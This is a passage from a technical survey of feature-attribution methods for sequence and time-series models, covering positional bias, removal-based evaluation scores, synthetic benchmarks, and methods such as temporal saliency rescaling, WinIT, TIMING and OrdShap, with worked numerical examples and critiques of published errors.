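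This experiment is the stronger of the two because a network that has seen every order has no reason to tie the class to a position. But all three sentences point to the same class, so a network could read only the last one and still be right nearly every time. High accuracy therefore doesn't show that the network uses the evidence wherever it occurs, and the preference for the last sentence could come from BERT rather than the explainer. The experiment could fix this by putting one causal sentence among two non-causal ones, rotating it through the three positions, and reporting accuracy for each. A network that was accurate in all three positions would have to be finding the causal sentence each time, so it would count against the explainer if it ranked anything outside that sentence highest.

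### Scores from removing the top-ranked elements

Most evaluations of explainers don't account for position. They remove the elements that an explainer ranks highest, usually by replacing them with a filler value, and measure how far the model's confidence falls. Removing elements that matter should make the prediction worse. Scores of this type are part of the evidence for both OrdShap and the positional version of LRP from Bakish and colleagues.

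Kamp and colleagues computed two common scores, comprehensiveness and sufficiency, on their shuffled punctuation marks. Comprehensiveness is the fall in confidence when the top-ranked token is removed, and sufficiency is the fall when only that token remains. Every result lay between −0.07 and 0.01, and the vanilla gradient scored 0.00 on both despite its positional skew. The scores can't detect an explainer's preference for certain positions when no token affects the prediction much.

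They can also reward such a preference. Suppose four elements have equal content, but their contributions are 0.25, 0.5, 1.25 and 2 only because later positions carry more weight. An explainer that ignored the input and always ranked elements from last to first would get the best possible result. A high score therefore doesn't show that an explainer responds to content. Evaluators often include a random ranking for comparison, and a fixed last-to-first ranking would be a useful addition for any model that may depend on order.

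The choice of filler also causes problems, particularly in time series, where no value reliably means "missing". Simic, Sabol and Veas (2022), in *Perturbation Effect*, argued that the usual score is misleading on such data because it ignores low-ranked elements. Their extended study, *A comprehensive analysis of perturbation methods in explainable AI feature attribution validation* (Šimić, Veas and Sabol, 2025), shows a case in which replacing any one or two elements drops the classifier's confidence from 1 to 0. This happens because the filler makes the series unlike anything the classifier was trained on. An evaluator who replaced only the top-ranked elements would see the drop and wrongly credit the explainer's ranking for it.

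The practice remains common in medicine. *Signal or noise?* (2026) applies twelve explainers to 90 networks that classify electrocardiograms. Replacing the 30 per cent of each recording that SmoothGrad ranked highest lowered the networks' AUROC to about 0.50, the level of guessing. Replacing the 30 per cent that GradCAM ranked highest lowered it only to 0.92. SmoothGrad may have found what the networks rely on. But if the parts it ranks highest are scattered across the recording, replacing them may also damage every heartbeat, and we can't tell from the fall in AUROC which explanation is right.

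The remedy from Šimić and colleagues builds on the degradation score, which removes elements in both directions. Let $M_i$ be the model's confidence after removing the $i$ most relevant elements, and $L_i$ its confidence after removing the $i$ least relevant. The degradation score is the average of $L_i-M_i$ over all steps. If the filler destroys every input, both curves collapse together and the score is near 0. If the explainer has the ranking backwards, the score is negative. Šimić and colleagues weight the differences so that early steps count most:

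$$\mathrm{DDS}=\sum_{i=1}^{n}(L_i-M_i)\left(\frac{n-i+1}{n}\right)^3 ,$$

and then divide by the largest attainable value. With ten steps, the first difference has a weight of 1, the fifth 0.216 and the last 0.001. Their Perturbation Effect Size measures consistency: the share of inputs with a positive DDS minus the share with a negative one. A third measure, the Consistency-Magnitude Index, is the harmonic mean of the two, or 0 if their signs conflict. It uses absolute values, so an explainer that reliably reverses the ranking scores as well as one that gets it right, on the grounds that a user can turn a reversed ranking round.

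In a worked example by Šimić and colleagues, the ranking of explainers depends on the filler. With random noise as the filler, masking one feature at a time ranks first, at 0.049, ahead of integrated gradients at 0.045. With the series mean, integrated gradients ranks first at 0.451 and single-feature masking drops to third, at 0.310. They propose using many fillers and averaging the ranks, with each filler weighted by the square of the best index any explainer achieves with it. The noise ranking then gets about 1 per cent of the total weight.

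Baer, Grau and colleagues (2025), in *Class-Dependent Perturbation Effects in Evaluating Time Series Attributions*, give a reason to doubt that weighting's assumption that the filler with the clearest separation is the most trustworthy. They ran five explainers with six kinds of filler on four standard datasets, and found that the fillers with the best average scores often had the largest differences between classes. On the two-class dataset FordA, occlusion with a zero filler had a degradation score of 0.205 for one of their networks. They also compute an adjusted score by subtracting half the difference between the classes, which for two classes of equal size gives the score of the worse class. Here the adjusted score was −0.001, so the explainer scored about 0.41 on one class and about zero on the other, although the average could be read as moderate success on both.

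Their explanation is that a classifier may associate a filler value with a class. If it already associates a flat stretch at zero with class 0, then zeroing the important part of a class 0 series supports the prediction, however good the explainer is. The Perturbation Effect Size detects only part of this problem because it counts only the signs of the scores, so a class whose scores are all barely above zero would look perfectly consistent.

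### When the true location is known

Artificial data offers a check, because whoever makes the data knows where the distinguishing pattern is. Baer, Grau and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do Class-Dependent Evaluation Effects Occur with Time Series Feature Attributions?*, generated 150-step series of random noise and added one pattern to each: a level shift, a pulse, a sine wave or a trend. In each of the eight datasets, the two classes contained the same type of pattern but differed in its strength (1 or 2) or its length (30 or 60 steps). They placed the pattern at random, so its position could not reveal the class. Two convolutional networks reached accuracies of at least 0.9 on these tasks, except that one network scored 0.72 on pulses of different strength.

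The researchers then scored three explainers on degradation and on how well the high-scoring steps matched the true location, where 0 is random and 1 is perfect. Averaged over explainers and networks, the location score was higher for the class with the stronger or longer pattern in seven of the eight datasets, while the degradation score was higher for the opposite class in six. Rank correlations between the two measures ranged from −0.18 to 0.29. In an extreme case, using sine waves of different strength and one network with a zero filler, integrated gradients had a degradation score of 0.78 on the weak waves and −0.07 on the strong ones, yet it located the weak waves less well (0.17 against 0.26).

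This shows that a good removal score is poor evidence that an explainer has found the pattern. It doesn't show which measure is wrong, because the network may not use the whole pattern. Šimić and colleagues object to location measures for this reason, arguing that an explainer is right to report only the part the network needs. Baer and colleagues accept this objection and suggest that their explainers responded to the edges of a level shift instead of its whole length.

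Two features of the data make the problem worse. When the classes differ in wave length, part of the evidence for a short wave is the noise that follows it, which lies outside the marked location. When they differ in strength, the cue can spread across the entire series, because Baer and colleagues standardised each series to the same overall variance. A stronger sine wave takes up more of that variance and leaves less for the background. The experiment's parameters imply that the noise outside the wave has a standard deviation of about 0.75 in the strong-wave class and 0.91 in the weak-wave class, so a network could identify the class from the background noise alone.

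Baer (2026) warns about shortcuts of this sort, including systematic differences in signal statistics between classes. Baer's software package, *xaitimesynth*, generates such data in a standard way, so researchers needn't write their own generators for each study. The user chooses a background and a pattern for each class, and can have the package place the pattern at random. The package adds the two together and stores a mask of ones and zeros that marks the steps where the pattern lies. It also computes several location measures. One of them, relevance mass accuracy, is the share of the total attribution that falls within the mask, so an explainer that spread its scores evenly over 100 steps would get 0.3 for a 30-step pattern.

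With random placement, the package could support the test for explainer position bias described at the start of this section. An analyst would group the test series by where the pattern begins, then compare the network's accuracy and the explainer's location score across groups. Baer and colleagues break down their results by class but not by the pattern's position.

### Known answers for both content and position

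A mask shows where the pattern is, but not whether its shape or its position distinguishes the classes. Suppose both classes contain the same pulse, early in one class and late in the other. Only the pulse's position separates the classes, but the mask marks the whole pulse in every series, so an explainer that highlights it gets a perfect score. The same explainer could score just as well if the pulse's shape differed between classes and its position were random.

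To test a method that returns separate scores for content and position, one would have to vary each independently and know the right answer for both. Two patterns, a bump and a dip, and two places are enough to show the requirements. The table gives the class under three possible rules:

| Rule | Bump, early | Bump, late | Dip, early | Dip, late |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Content only | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
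| Position only | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Combination | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

All four kinds of series should be equally common. A sound method should then give position zero importance under the content rule and content zero importance under the position rule. If a method gave late places some importance under the content rule, that importance would come from the explainer's own preference, the error that splitting a score can't correct. Under the combination rule, neither the pattern nor the place predicts the class by itself. The whole effect is an interaction, and a fair test would check whether the method reports it as one, since any division between content and position is a convention.

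Even these answers describe the rule rather than the network. A network can classify every series correctly under the content rule and still be more confident when the bump comes late, in which case a small position score is accurate. The analyst can measure the network directly by inserting each pattern at each place in the same background and recording the output. Four runs per background cover every combination. After choosing a reference pattern and a reference place, the analyst can check both scores against the recorded outputs. This is easy for artificial series, where a bump can go anywhere, but much harder for hospital records, where many orders of events are impossible.

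## Time steps and variables in multivariate time series

A multivariate time series records several variables over time, such as the temperature, pressure and vibration of a pump. The model's input is a grid with a row for each variable and a column for each time step, and an explainer returns a score for every cell. These scores can be wrong about the variable or the time step. If the model relied on the vibration at the minute the pump began to fail, an explainer may give high scores to the temperature at that minute, or to the vibration at a different minute. When the columns are evenly spaced, position and timing coincide, so "time step" can refer to both here.

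### Right moment, wrong variable

Ismail, Gunady and colleagues (2020), in *Benchmarking Deep Learning Interpretability in Time Series Predictions*, measured both errors on artificial grids of 50 variables by 50 time steps. They drew each variable from a random process, then marked a block of cells by adding 1 in one class and subtracting 1 in the other. The block was in the middle of every grid in some designs and moved from sample to sample in others. Some blocks covered a few variables for most of the series, and others covered most variables for a few steps. Combining these designs with seven random processes gave 70 datasets.

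They trained recurrent networks (LSTMs), transformers and temporal convolutional networks, which slide filters along the time axis. They ran ten explainers, including the plain gradient, integrated gradients, occlusion and sampled Shapley values, and reported results for networks with accuracy above 95 per cent. To test an explanation, they replaced its highest-scoring cells with new samples from the background process. This avoids the unfamiliar filler values that distort many removal tests. They also compared the high-scoring cells with the known block.

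The explainers located time steps better than variables. Within an informative step, they tended to give nearly every variable a high score, whatever its value. The choice of network affected the results more than the choice of explainer. On LSTMs, removing the top-ranked input cells lowered accuracy about as much as removing random ones. In *Time to Focus*, Mercier, Bhatt and colleagues (2022) later compared explainers using a convolutional classifier and six datasets, and again found that none was best on every measure.

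Ismail and colleagues traced the failure to the combination of time and variable axes by reshaping images of handwritten digits. When they fed a digit to a temporal convolutional network as one variable over 784 steps, the explanations were readable. When they used two variables over 392 steps, or 28 variables over 28 steps, the explanations were much harder to read. An image network, which treats the grid as a picture, also gave readable explanations. They conclude that explainers conflate time and variables when the input has both, but they do not identify the mathematical mechanism.

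For gradients, part of the mechanism probably lies in the network's first layer. There, an LSTM or temporal convolutional network mixes all the variables at a time step, using the same weights at every step. The gradient for a cell combines those weights with the signal that travels back to that step. If the signal is large, every variable with a sizeable weight gets a large gradient. A filter in an image network covers only a small patch of rows and columns, so distant variables don't share a signal in this way.

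If this account is right, some of the scores counted as wrong are accurate. The network would respond to a change in the noisy variable, even though that variable carries no information about the class. In designs where the informative variables differ between samples, the network has to be sensitive to every variable. As with the shuffled punctuation marks, an analyst has to check what the network responds to before concluding that the explainer is wrong.

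In two of the designs, the class depends on where the block lies and not on its values. The block's time window determines the class in one design, and its group of variables does in the other. Ismail and colleagues still measured only whether the scores highlighted the block, which can't show whether an explainer separates position from content.

### Temporal saliency rescaling on a small grid

Their remedy, temporal saliency rescaling, works on top of any existing explainer. It measures how much the whole set of scores changes when the analyst masks a time step, then does the same for single variables, and multiplies the two results. If $R_{i,t}(X)$ is the original score of variable $i$ at step $t$, and $\bar X$ is the input after masking, each measurement is

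$$\Delta=\sum_{i,t}\big|R_{i,t}(X)-R_{i,t}(\bar X)\big| .$$

Take a model that adds up the pump's readings at each step, squares each sum, and outputs half the total of the squares. The readings are:

| | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Pressure | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Vibration | 0 | 3 | 0 |

The sums are 1, 4 and 1, so the output is 9. Each cell's gradient equals the sum for its step, which gives all three variables a score of 4 at step 2, including the temperature, whose reading is 0. Ismail and colleagues observed this error, in which the scores identify the right time step but do not distinguish among the variables.

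The analyst scores each time step by setting its column to 0 and adding up the changes in the gradients. Masking step 2 lowers three gradients from 4 to 0, a total change of 12. Masking step 1 or step 3 gives a total change of 3. The analyst then drops every step that scores below a chosen threshold, say 5, which leaves only step 2.

To score the variables, the analyst masks one reading at a time within step 2. Without the vibration reading, the sum falls from 4 to 1, and so does each of the three gradients, so the gradients change by 9 in total. Masking the pressure gives a total change of 3, and masking the temperature gives 0. Multiplying by the time score of 12 gives 108 for vibration, 36 for pressure and 0 for temperature. The method finds a difference between the variables that the gradient missed because masking, unlike the gradient here, reflects the size of each reading.

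The published algorithm is ambiguous about how it masks variables. Its description refers to masking a variable at one time step, but its formula sets that variable to 0 at every step. Ismail and colleagues also give a faster variant that explicitly masks whole rows. On a 50-by-50 grid, it takes 100 runs of the underlying explainer, compared with up to 2,550 for single cells. On the pump data, masking whole rows gives variable scores of 3, 6 and 9, so the temperature at step 2 now gets 3 × 12 = 36, even though its reading there is still 0. The score comes from its reading at step 1. Multiplying a row score by a column score also fixes the ratio between variables at every step, so the result can't show that pressure matters early and vibration matters late.

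In tests on a temporal convolutional network, rescaling the plain gradient raised the area under the precision-recall curve from 0.331 to 0.399 when the block stayed in the middle, and from 0.225 to 0.335 when it moved. The rescaled gradient did better than the unmodified explainers in the comparison, but its results were still low. In the standard-sized designs, the block covers more than 35 per cent of the grid, so even with random scores, over a third of the total would fall inside it. Rescaling did not bring the same improvement to SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the input.

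The time score is also easy to mistake for position importance. If the vibration reading of 3 had come at step 1 instead of step 2, the pump model's output would still be 9, because the model treats all steps alike. Yet step 2 had a time score of 12 and step 1 had a score of 3, entirely because of the readings at those steps. A model that gave step 2 twice the weight would produce the same time score of 12 from readings that added up to only 2. Rescaling ranks the time steps and variables in the series as recorded, but it never moves a value to another time. *Temporal Island Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Clinical Time-Series Models* (2026) also notes that the output is still a flat attribution map, with a single number for each cell.

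### Delayed effects and redundant readings

A reading can affect a prediction several steps later, and neighbouring readings often carry the same information. If vibration stays high for an hour, masking one minute of it may change nothing. Leung, Rooke and colleagues (2023), in *Temporal Dependencies in Feature Importance for Time Series Prediction*, address both problems with a method called WinIT, for models that make a new prediction at every step. Let $i(S)_a^b$ be the change in the prediction at time $b$ when variable $S$ is unknown from time $a$ to time $b$. For $a<b$, the importance of the reading at $a$ is

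$$I(S,a,b)=i(S)_a^b-i(S)_{a+1}^b .$$

Suppose a spike at step 5 triggers an alarm at step 7. Hiding the variable from step 5 to step 7 changes the prediction by 0.8, while hiding only steps 6 and 7 changes it by 0.1. The reading at step 5 therefore scores the difference, 0.7. Hiding the variable from step 4 to step 7 also changes the prediction by 0.8, so the reading at step 4 scores 0. WinIT averages these scores over a window of later predictions. It replaces hidden readings with samples from a second network trained to continue the variable from its past, which keeps the altered series more realistic than zeros would.

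Leung and colleagues tested WinIT on three artificial series in which the label changed two steps after the first spike in one of them. WinIT's area under the precision-recall curve was 0.996. FIT, an earlier method that measures each reading's effect on the prediction at the same step, scored 0.803 when the label changed immediately and 0.002 when it changed after the delay. WinIT's window has to cover the delay. Its results improved until the window reached three steps, the minimum for a two-step delay, and then levelled off.

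WinIT's formula itself favours earlier readings over later ones that repeat them. Suppose the readings at steps 5 and 6 are identical and either would trigger the alarm. If the analyst hides the variable from step 6 onwards, the second network can use the reading at step 5 to predict the missing value, so the prediction barely changes. Hiding both readings changes it a lot. The earlier reading therefore gets nearly all the credit, whereas Shapley values computed by masking would divide it equally. This is a reasonable convention if the aim is to find when new information arrived, but it could make a model seem to rely on early readings more than it does.

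The preference also affects evaluation. On a hospital dataset for predicting deaths, removing the 5 per cent of readings that WinIT ranked highest lowered the model's AUC by 0.098, compared with 0.068 for the next-best method. But the test also removed every later reading of the same variable, so in a 48-hour record, flagging hour 5 removes 44 readings, while flagging hour 45 removes four. Leung and colleagues point out that this favours explainers that pick early readings. WinIT still came first when they repeated the test with two masking rules that reduce this advantage.

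In the same experiment, integrated gradients concentrated on recent hours. Leung and colleagues suggest that this is because gradients shrink as they pass back through a recurrent network. If so, the emphasis on recent hours comes at least partly from the network, which responds less to small changes in earlier readings.

Jang, Kim and Yang (2025), in *TIMING*, modify integrated gradients instead. With a baseline of zeros, the usual method scales the whole series down together, so a peak remains a peak until everything reaches zero. The method therefore never tests a reading while part of its surroundings is missing. TIMING randomly selects segments of consecutive readings, scales only those down to zero, and leaves the rest at their real values. Let $M$ be a grid that contains 1 for the selected cells and 0 for the others. The score for variable $d$ at step $t$ is

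$$\mathbb{E}_M\!\left[\,x_{t,d}\int_0^1\frac{\partial F\big(\alpha\,M\odot x+(1-M)\odot x\big)}{\partial x_{t,d}}\,d\alpha\;\Big|\;M_{t,d}=1\right],$$

where $F$ is the predicted probability of the chosen class, $\odot$ multiplies cell by cell, and the average covers the random selections that include the cell.

For example, suppose a model multiplies two readings, 2 and 3. Ordinary integrated gradients divides the output of 6 equally, giving 3 to each reading. When only one reading shrinks to zero, that reading gets the full 6. If half of the selections that include a given reading contain it alone and half contain both, each reading averages 4.5. The scores then sum to 9, although the output is 6. Jang and colleagues acknowledge that testing each reading in several contexts sacrifices completeness.

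They also propose a different removal test. If one reading raises a prediction by 0.3 and another lowers it by 0.3, removing both together appears to have no effect. Their cumulative prediction difference removes readings one at a time and adds up the size of each change, which gives 0.6 in this example (or twice that if, as in their definition, it counts both class probabilities). On the hospital data, with zero as the filler, the scores were:

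| Method | Cumulative prediction difference |
|---|---|
| TIMING | 0.366 ± 0.021 |
| Integrated gradients, random single cells | 0.354 ± 0.022 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.342 ± 0.021 |
| WinIT | 0.020 ± 0.001 |

Selecting segments instead of single cells improved the score by 0.012, about half a standard error, although a fold-by-fold comparison might show a clearer difference. With the average value as the filler, TIMING scored 0.177 and integrated gradients scored 0.172. The gain was much larger elsewhere, and the score more than doubled on data from industrial boilers.

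The test probably explains part of WinIT's poor result. If WinIT picks the first reading that carries some information, removing only that reading leaves later copies of that information in place, so the prediction hardly changes. TIMING measures the effect of shrinking readings to zero, and the test also sets readings to zero. A method can also score well on the test without finding the right cells, a problem Baer and colleagues found with other removal tests. On one artificial dataset, TIMING had the highest cumulative prediction difference, but two methods that learn a mask located the informative cells better.

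*TempShap* (Zhao, Chelnokova and colleagues, 2026) returns to Shapley values and treats every cell as a separate player. For models that forecast several steps ahead, it scores how much each cell reduces the error at each forecast step. Averaging the sizes of these scores shows when in the input a variable matters and how far into the forecast its influence extends. Because the scores are calculated from the true outcome, they explain the forecast's accuracy rather than the forecast itself. TempShap replaces each reading with its average in place, so, like WinIT and TIMING, it doesn't test what would happen if the same reading came at another time.

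### Effects that pass through later values

*The Failures of Marginal Influence-Based Attribution Methods for Global Time Series Explanations* (2026) argues that standard methods can't distinguish a reading's direct effect on a forecast from an effect that passes through later readings. Its first example has two readings, in which the second depends on the first plus random noise. With illustrative coefficients, let $x_2$ equal $0.5x_1$ plus noise, and compare two forecasters:

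$$f_1=2x_2,\qquad f_2=2x_2-2x_1 .$$

The first forecaster ignores $x_1$ and the second uses it. The paper scores $x_1$ by how much learning its value alone changes the expected forecast. If $x_1$ is one unit above average, $x_2$ is half a unit higher on average, so the expected value of $f_1$ rises by 1, while that of $f_2$ changes by 1 − 2 = −1. Because the score takes absolute values, $x_1$ gets the same importance in both. The proof is valid for that score, but keeping the signs would distinguish these two forecasters.

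The proof also doesn't apply to every method the paper names. KernelSHAP, as analysts usually run it, replaces $x_1$ while leaving $x_2$ alone. That can't change $f_1$, so $x_1$ correctly gets zero. Shapley values give $x_1$ a non-zero score only when missing inputs are predicted from the remaining ones, though the paper states the theorem for independent values too. Suppose both readings average zero and take the values 2 and 1. If the explainer predicts a missing $x_2$ from $x_1$, each reading gets half of the forecast of 2. If it fills in the average instead, $x_1$ gets 0 and $x_2$ gets 2. Zhao and colleagues cite this choice as the distinction between explanations that are true to the data and those that are true to the model.

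The paper's own experiments support the correction. They include a third forecaster, $f_3$, described below. The table gives the score for $x_1$ from a selection of methods, including ShapTime, which adapts Shapley values to time series, and Dynamask, which learns a mask over the grid:

| Method | $f_1$: should be 0 | $f_2$: should be above 0 | $f_3$: should be 0, per the paper |
|---|---|---|---|
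| KernelSHAP | 0.00 | 0.42 | 0.20 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.00 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| ShapTime | 1.27 | 1.60 | 1.80 |
| WinIT | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Dynamask | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.00 |

KernelSHAP and integrated gradients both distinguish $f_1$ from $f_2$. The paper describes WinIT and Dynamask as closer to its goal because they use more realistic replacements. But WinIT gives $x_1$ no credit even when the forecaster uses it, and Dynamask gives it almost none.

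The third forecaster comes from an example without noise, where $x_2$ is always exactly $0.5x_1$. With illustrative coefficients again, let

$$f_3=2x_2+4(x_2-0.5x_1).$$

The part in brackets is zero for every real input, so $f_3$ and $f_1$ always give the same forecast. The paper concludes that $x_1$ should get zero credit from both. It defines a direct effect as one that remains when all the other inputs are known. But by that definition $x_2$ has no direct effect either, because $x_1$ determines it. Neither input would get any credit, although the forecast changes whenever they do. Real inputs provide no basis for choosing between $x_1$ and $x_2$, since $f_1$ would give the same forecasts if it used $x_1$ in place of $2x_2$.

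Whether a non-zero score for $x_1$ is a mistake also depends on the purpose of the attribution. If a faulty sensor reports $x_2$ as 0 when $x_1$ is 2, $f_1$ forecasts 0 and $f_3$ forecasts −4. An engineer checking the model before deployment would want to know that $f_3$ can respond to $x_1$, but that response may be irrelevant to someone explaining forecasts from working sensors. *Conditional Attribution for Root Cause Analysis in Time-Series Anomaly Detection* (2026) is concerned with this second purpose when it objects to methods that break the dependencies between readings.

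The paper is inconsistent about whether using a single score causes the failure. Its abstract says the main failure is in the calculation, not the scalar format, but a later section calls the failure fundamentally representational. The paper proposes replacing the single score with a table of scores indexed by input variable, input time and forecast variable. For a forecaster with one output, this still gives one number for each input variable at each time. The dependency graph the table is supposed to recover has arrows only from inputs to forecasts, so it can't show one reading affecting a forecast through another either.

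There is a sound argument for reporting more than one number, though it is narrower than the paper's. In the noisy example, if $x_1$ rises by one unit and $x_2$ is held fixed, $f_1$ doesn't change and $f_2$ falls by 2. This is the direct effect. If $x_2$ is free to respond, $f_1$ rises by 1 and $f_2$ falls by 1, which is the total effect. A single score can't measure both. Computing the total effect also requires an assumption about how readings influence one another in the world, which can't be derived from the forecaster alone. *Global Explanations for Multivariate Time Series Forecasting Models via K-Order Markov Approximations* (2026) instead approximates the forecaster with a simpler model and scores the influence of each variable on each other variable at each delay.

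## Separating position from content by reordering the input

Masking leaves every element in place, so it can't show whether a late glucose test would matter as much earlier in the record. An analyst needs to see the same element in different positions to find out. PoSHAP uses other sequences in the dataset where the element appears in different positions, while OrdShap moves the elements around within one sequence.

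### Averaging by position over a dataset

In *Positional SHAP (PoSHAP) for Interpretation of machine learning models*, Dickinson and Meyer (2022) trained recurrent networks to predict properties of peptides (short chains of amino acids), such as how strongly they bind to the proteins that display fragments to the immune system. The peptides had eight to ten amino acids, and an end marker padded the shorter ones to ten. Dickinson and Meyer ran KernelSHAP on each test peptide, then averaged each amino acid's scores at each position. For the binding models, the resulting table reproduced known motifs, which are patterns of amino acids that favour binding in particular positions.

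They also tested whether positions depend on one another. For example, they took every score for glycine in position 2, split the scores by whether lysine came next, and checked whether the two groups differed. They did this for every combination of amino acids and positions, and corrected for the number of tests.

PoSHAP can't separate the effects of position and content in a single prediction, because it scores every amino acid in its original place. It averages lysine's scores at position 2 over one group of peptides and at position 9 over another, and the two groups may also differ in their other amino acids. For any one peptide, the analyst has a single score per amino acid and doesn't know how moving its lysine would change the prediction.

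The table also requires a position to mean the same thing in every sequence. That is reasonable for peptides of nearly equal length, but the fortieth entry of a hospital record may be the last for one patient and fall in the first third for another. Some cells would also stay empty, since a patient cannot be discharged before being admitted.

The baseline in this study may have introduced a distortion of its own. Dickinson and Meyer used k-means clustering, which averages similar inputs, to summarise the training peptides as 100 weighted samples. Their networks take each amino acid as an integer from 0 to 20. If they clustered those integers, as their description suggests, the average of amino acids 3 and 7 would be amino acid 5, which may resemble neither.

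### Reordering, then masking

OrdShap (Hill et al., NeurIPS 2025) needs only one sequence and access to the model's outputs. Let $\pi$ be an order of the $n$ elements and $\pi(i)$ the place of element $i$ in it. The analyst arranges the whole sequence in order $\pi$, then masks every element outside a subset $S$. The model's output is $v(S,\pi)$, which equals the ordinary $v(S)$ when $\pi$ is the original order.

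The analyst has to reorder the sequence before masking. If the analyst masked first and shuffled only the remaining elements among their own positions, a single remaining element could not move. Hill and colleagues prove that elements would then not appear in every position equally often. Reordering the complete sequence avoids this.

Let $\phi_i(\pi)$ be the ordinary Shapley value of element $i$ when the sequence is in order $\pi$. OrdShap averages it over all the orders that put $i$ in place $\ell$:

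$$\gamma_{i,\ell}=\frac{1}{(n-1)!}\sum_{\pi:\,\pi(i)=\ell}\phi_i(\pi).$$

The results form a matrix with a row for each element and a column for each place. An element's value importance is the average of its row, and its position importance is the slope of the straight line that best fits the row:

$$\bar\gamma_i=\frac1n\sum_{\ell=1}^{n}\gamma_{i,\ell},\qquad \beta_i=\frac{\sum_\ell(\ell-\bar\ell)(\gamma_{i,\ell}-\bar\gamma_i)}{\sum_\ell(\ell-\bar\ell)^2},\qquad \bar\ell=\frac{n+1}{2}.$$

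A positive slope means that the element adds more to the output when it comes later.

Take the earlier game, in which a hat is worth 3 only after a bag, cut down to one of each. The player draws the hat and then the bag, so the output is 0 and both ordinary Shapley values are 0. In the reverse order the output is 3. Neither item is worth anything without the other, so each gets 1.5. The matrix and its two summaries are:

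| | First place | Second place | Value importance | Position importance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hat | 0 | 1.5 | 0.75 | +1.5 |
| Bag | 1.5 | 0 | 0.75 | −1.5 |

OrdShap shows that both items can contribute, the hat when it comes later and the bag when it comes earlier, although the ordinary scores suggest that neither matters. The two slopes describe a single rule, that the bag must come before the hat. In a longer sequence, an analyst who saw only the hat's row couldn't tell whether the model follows this rule or generally gives a higher output when the hat comes late.

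### The sign of the hat's slope

The published version of the game has six items: three hats, a bag and two right-hand gloves. The matrix is small enough to compute exactly. When a hat is in place $\ell$, the bag comes before it in $(\ell-1)/5$ of the orders, and the hat then gets half of its worth of 3. The bag gets the other half for each hat that follows it.

| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | Value importance | Position importance |
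|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each hat | 0 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 1.2 | 1.5 | 0.75 | +0.3 |
| Bag | 4.5 | 3.6 | 2.7 | 1.8 | 0.9 | 0 | 2.25 | −0.9 |
| Each glove | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Hill and colleagues correctly write that the hats gain value in later places. A few lines later, they mistakenly describe the hat's coefficient as strongly negative and say that this indicates reduced value in later places. The hat's slope is positive, and their description would fit the bag instead. The same sentence appears in the first version of their paper, from July 2025, but their conference slides correctly state that a positive position importance means an element matters more when it is later.

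Position importance is a slope, the change in score per place, while value importance is an amount of output, so comparing the two numbers directly is misleading. For the same total change from first place to last, the slope is smaller in a longer sequence. In both games the hat's score runs from 0 in first place to 1.5 in last place, but its slope is 1.5 with two items and 0.3 with six. In a record of 150 entries, a slope of 0.001 looks negligible beside a value importance of 0.05, but moving the entry from first place to last would change its score by about 0.15.

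### What the two scores describe

The observed order does not affect the matrix, because OrdShap averages over every order of the same items. A player who drew the bag first would have 9 instead of 0, but the matrix would be the same. Likewise, two patients with the same entries in different orders would get the same value and position importances, even if the model predicted a long stay for one and a short stay for the other.

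To explain the prediction for the actual order, an analyst has to find the cell in each element's row that matches its actual position. That cell is still an average over all arrangements of the other elements. For example, the bag was drawn fourth and its cell for fourth place is 1.8, although masking it in the real sequence doesn't change the prediction. OrdShap is therefore a useful addition to an ordinary attribution but doesn't replace it.

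In the earlier example of elements A and B, each element contributes $vw$, with $v=8$ for A and $v=1$ for B, and the four places have weights of 0.125, 0.25, 0.625 and 1. A's row is 1, 2, 5 and 8, so its value importance is 4, while B's is 0.5. This recovers the 8 to 1 ratio of their contents, which was not visible in their equal masking scores. But their position importance, given by the slopes, has the same ratio, at 2.4 for A and 0.3 for B, although the same four weights apply to both. Position importance measures how much an element's contribution varies with its place, and this variation is larger for an element with stronger content.

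### Games in which order matters

In an ordinary cooperative game, each group has a single worth, whatever order its members join in. *Implementation and Computation of a Value for Generalized Characteristic Function Games* (2014) describes a case where order matters, in which several universities share the cost of inviting a foreign expert and the cost depends on the route between them. *On values for generalized characteristic functions* (Sanchez and Bergantiños, 1997) extended the Shapley value to such games. Their value takes a group in a given order, inserts a new member at every possible place, and averages the resulting gains over all groups and orders.

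Hill and colleagues prove that value importance equals the Sanchez-Bergantiños value of a particular game. In this game, the worth of an ordered group is the model's average output over all full orders that keep the group's members in that relative order, with everything else masked. An element that never changes the output in any order therefore gets 0, as the gloves do. The value importances also add up to the average output over all orders, provided the fully masked sequence gives an output of 0. They add up to 1.5 (the average of 0 and 3) for the hat and bag and to 4.5 in the six-item game, although the output for the observed order is 0 in both games.

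Hill and colleagues describe this as the unique value that satisfies the chosen axioms, but other axioms lead to other values. Van den Brink, González-Arangüena and colleagues (2014), in *Order monotonic solutions for generalized characteristic functions*, name two main solutions for these games, the Nowak-Radzik value and the later Sanchez-Bergantiños value. The Nowak-Radzik value counts only the gain when a member joins at the end. The hat adds 3 when it follows the bag, while the bag adds nothing when it follows the hat, so the hat would get 1.5 and the bag 0. The Sanchez-Bergantiños axioms instead treat the two items as equals because each is worth nothing alone. An analyst could defend either answer. Position importance has no comparable guarantee, because the axioms apply only to a row's average, not its slope.

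### Computing the scores

Ten elements have 1,024 subsets and 3,628,800 orders, so an exact answer requires about 3.7 billion model runs. Hill and colleagues therefore propose two approximations.

The sampling algorithm estimates the whole matrix. For each of the $n$ elements, it draws a random order and a random subset of the other elements, runs the model with and without the element, and credits the difference to the element's position in that order. If it draws $L$ orders and $K$ subsets per order, the number of model runs is proportional to $nKL$.

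The published pseudocode for this algorithm contains errors that would make a literal implementation give wrong results. The subset it constructs never includes the element in question, so removing that element always gives a difference of 0. The pseudocode also divides every cell by the total number of draws, although only about one draw in $n$ lands in each cell.

The least-squares algorithm skips the matrix and fits both summaries directly. It assumes that each unmasked element adds its value importance, plus its position importance multiplied by its distance from the middle place:

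$$v(S,\pi)-v(\varnothing)\;\approx\;\sum_{i\in S}\Big[\alpha_i+\big(\pi(i)-\bar\ell\big)\beta_i\Big].$$

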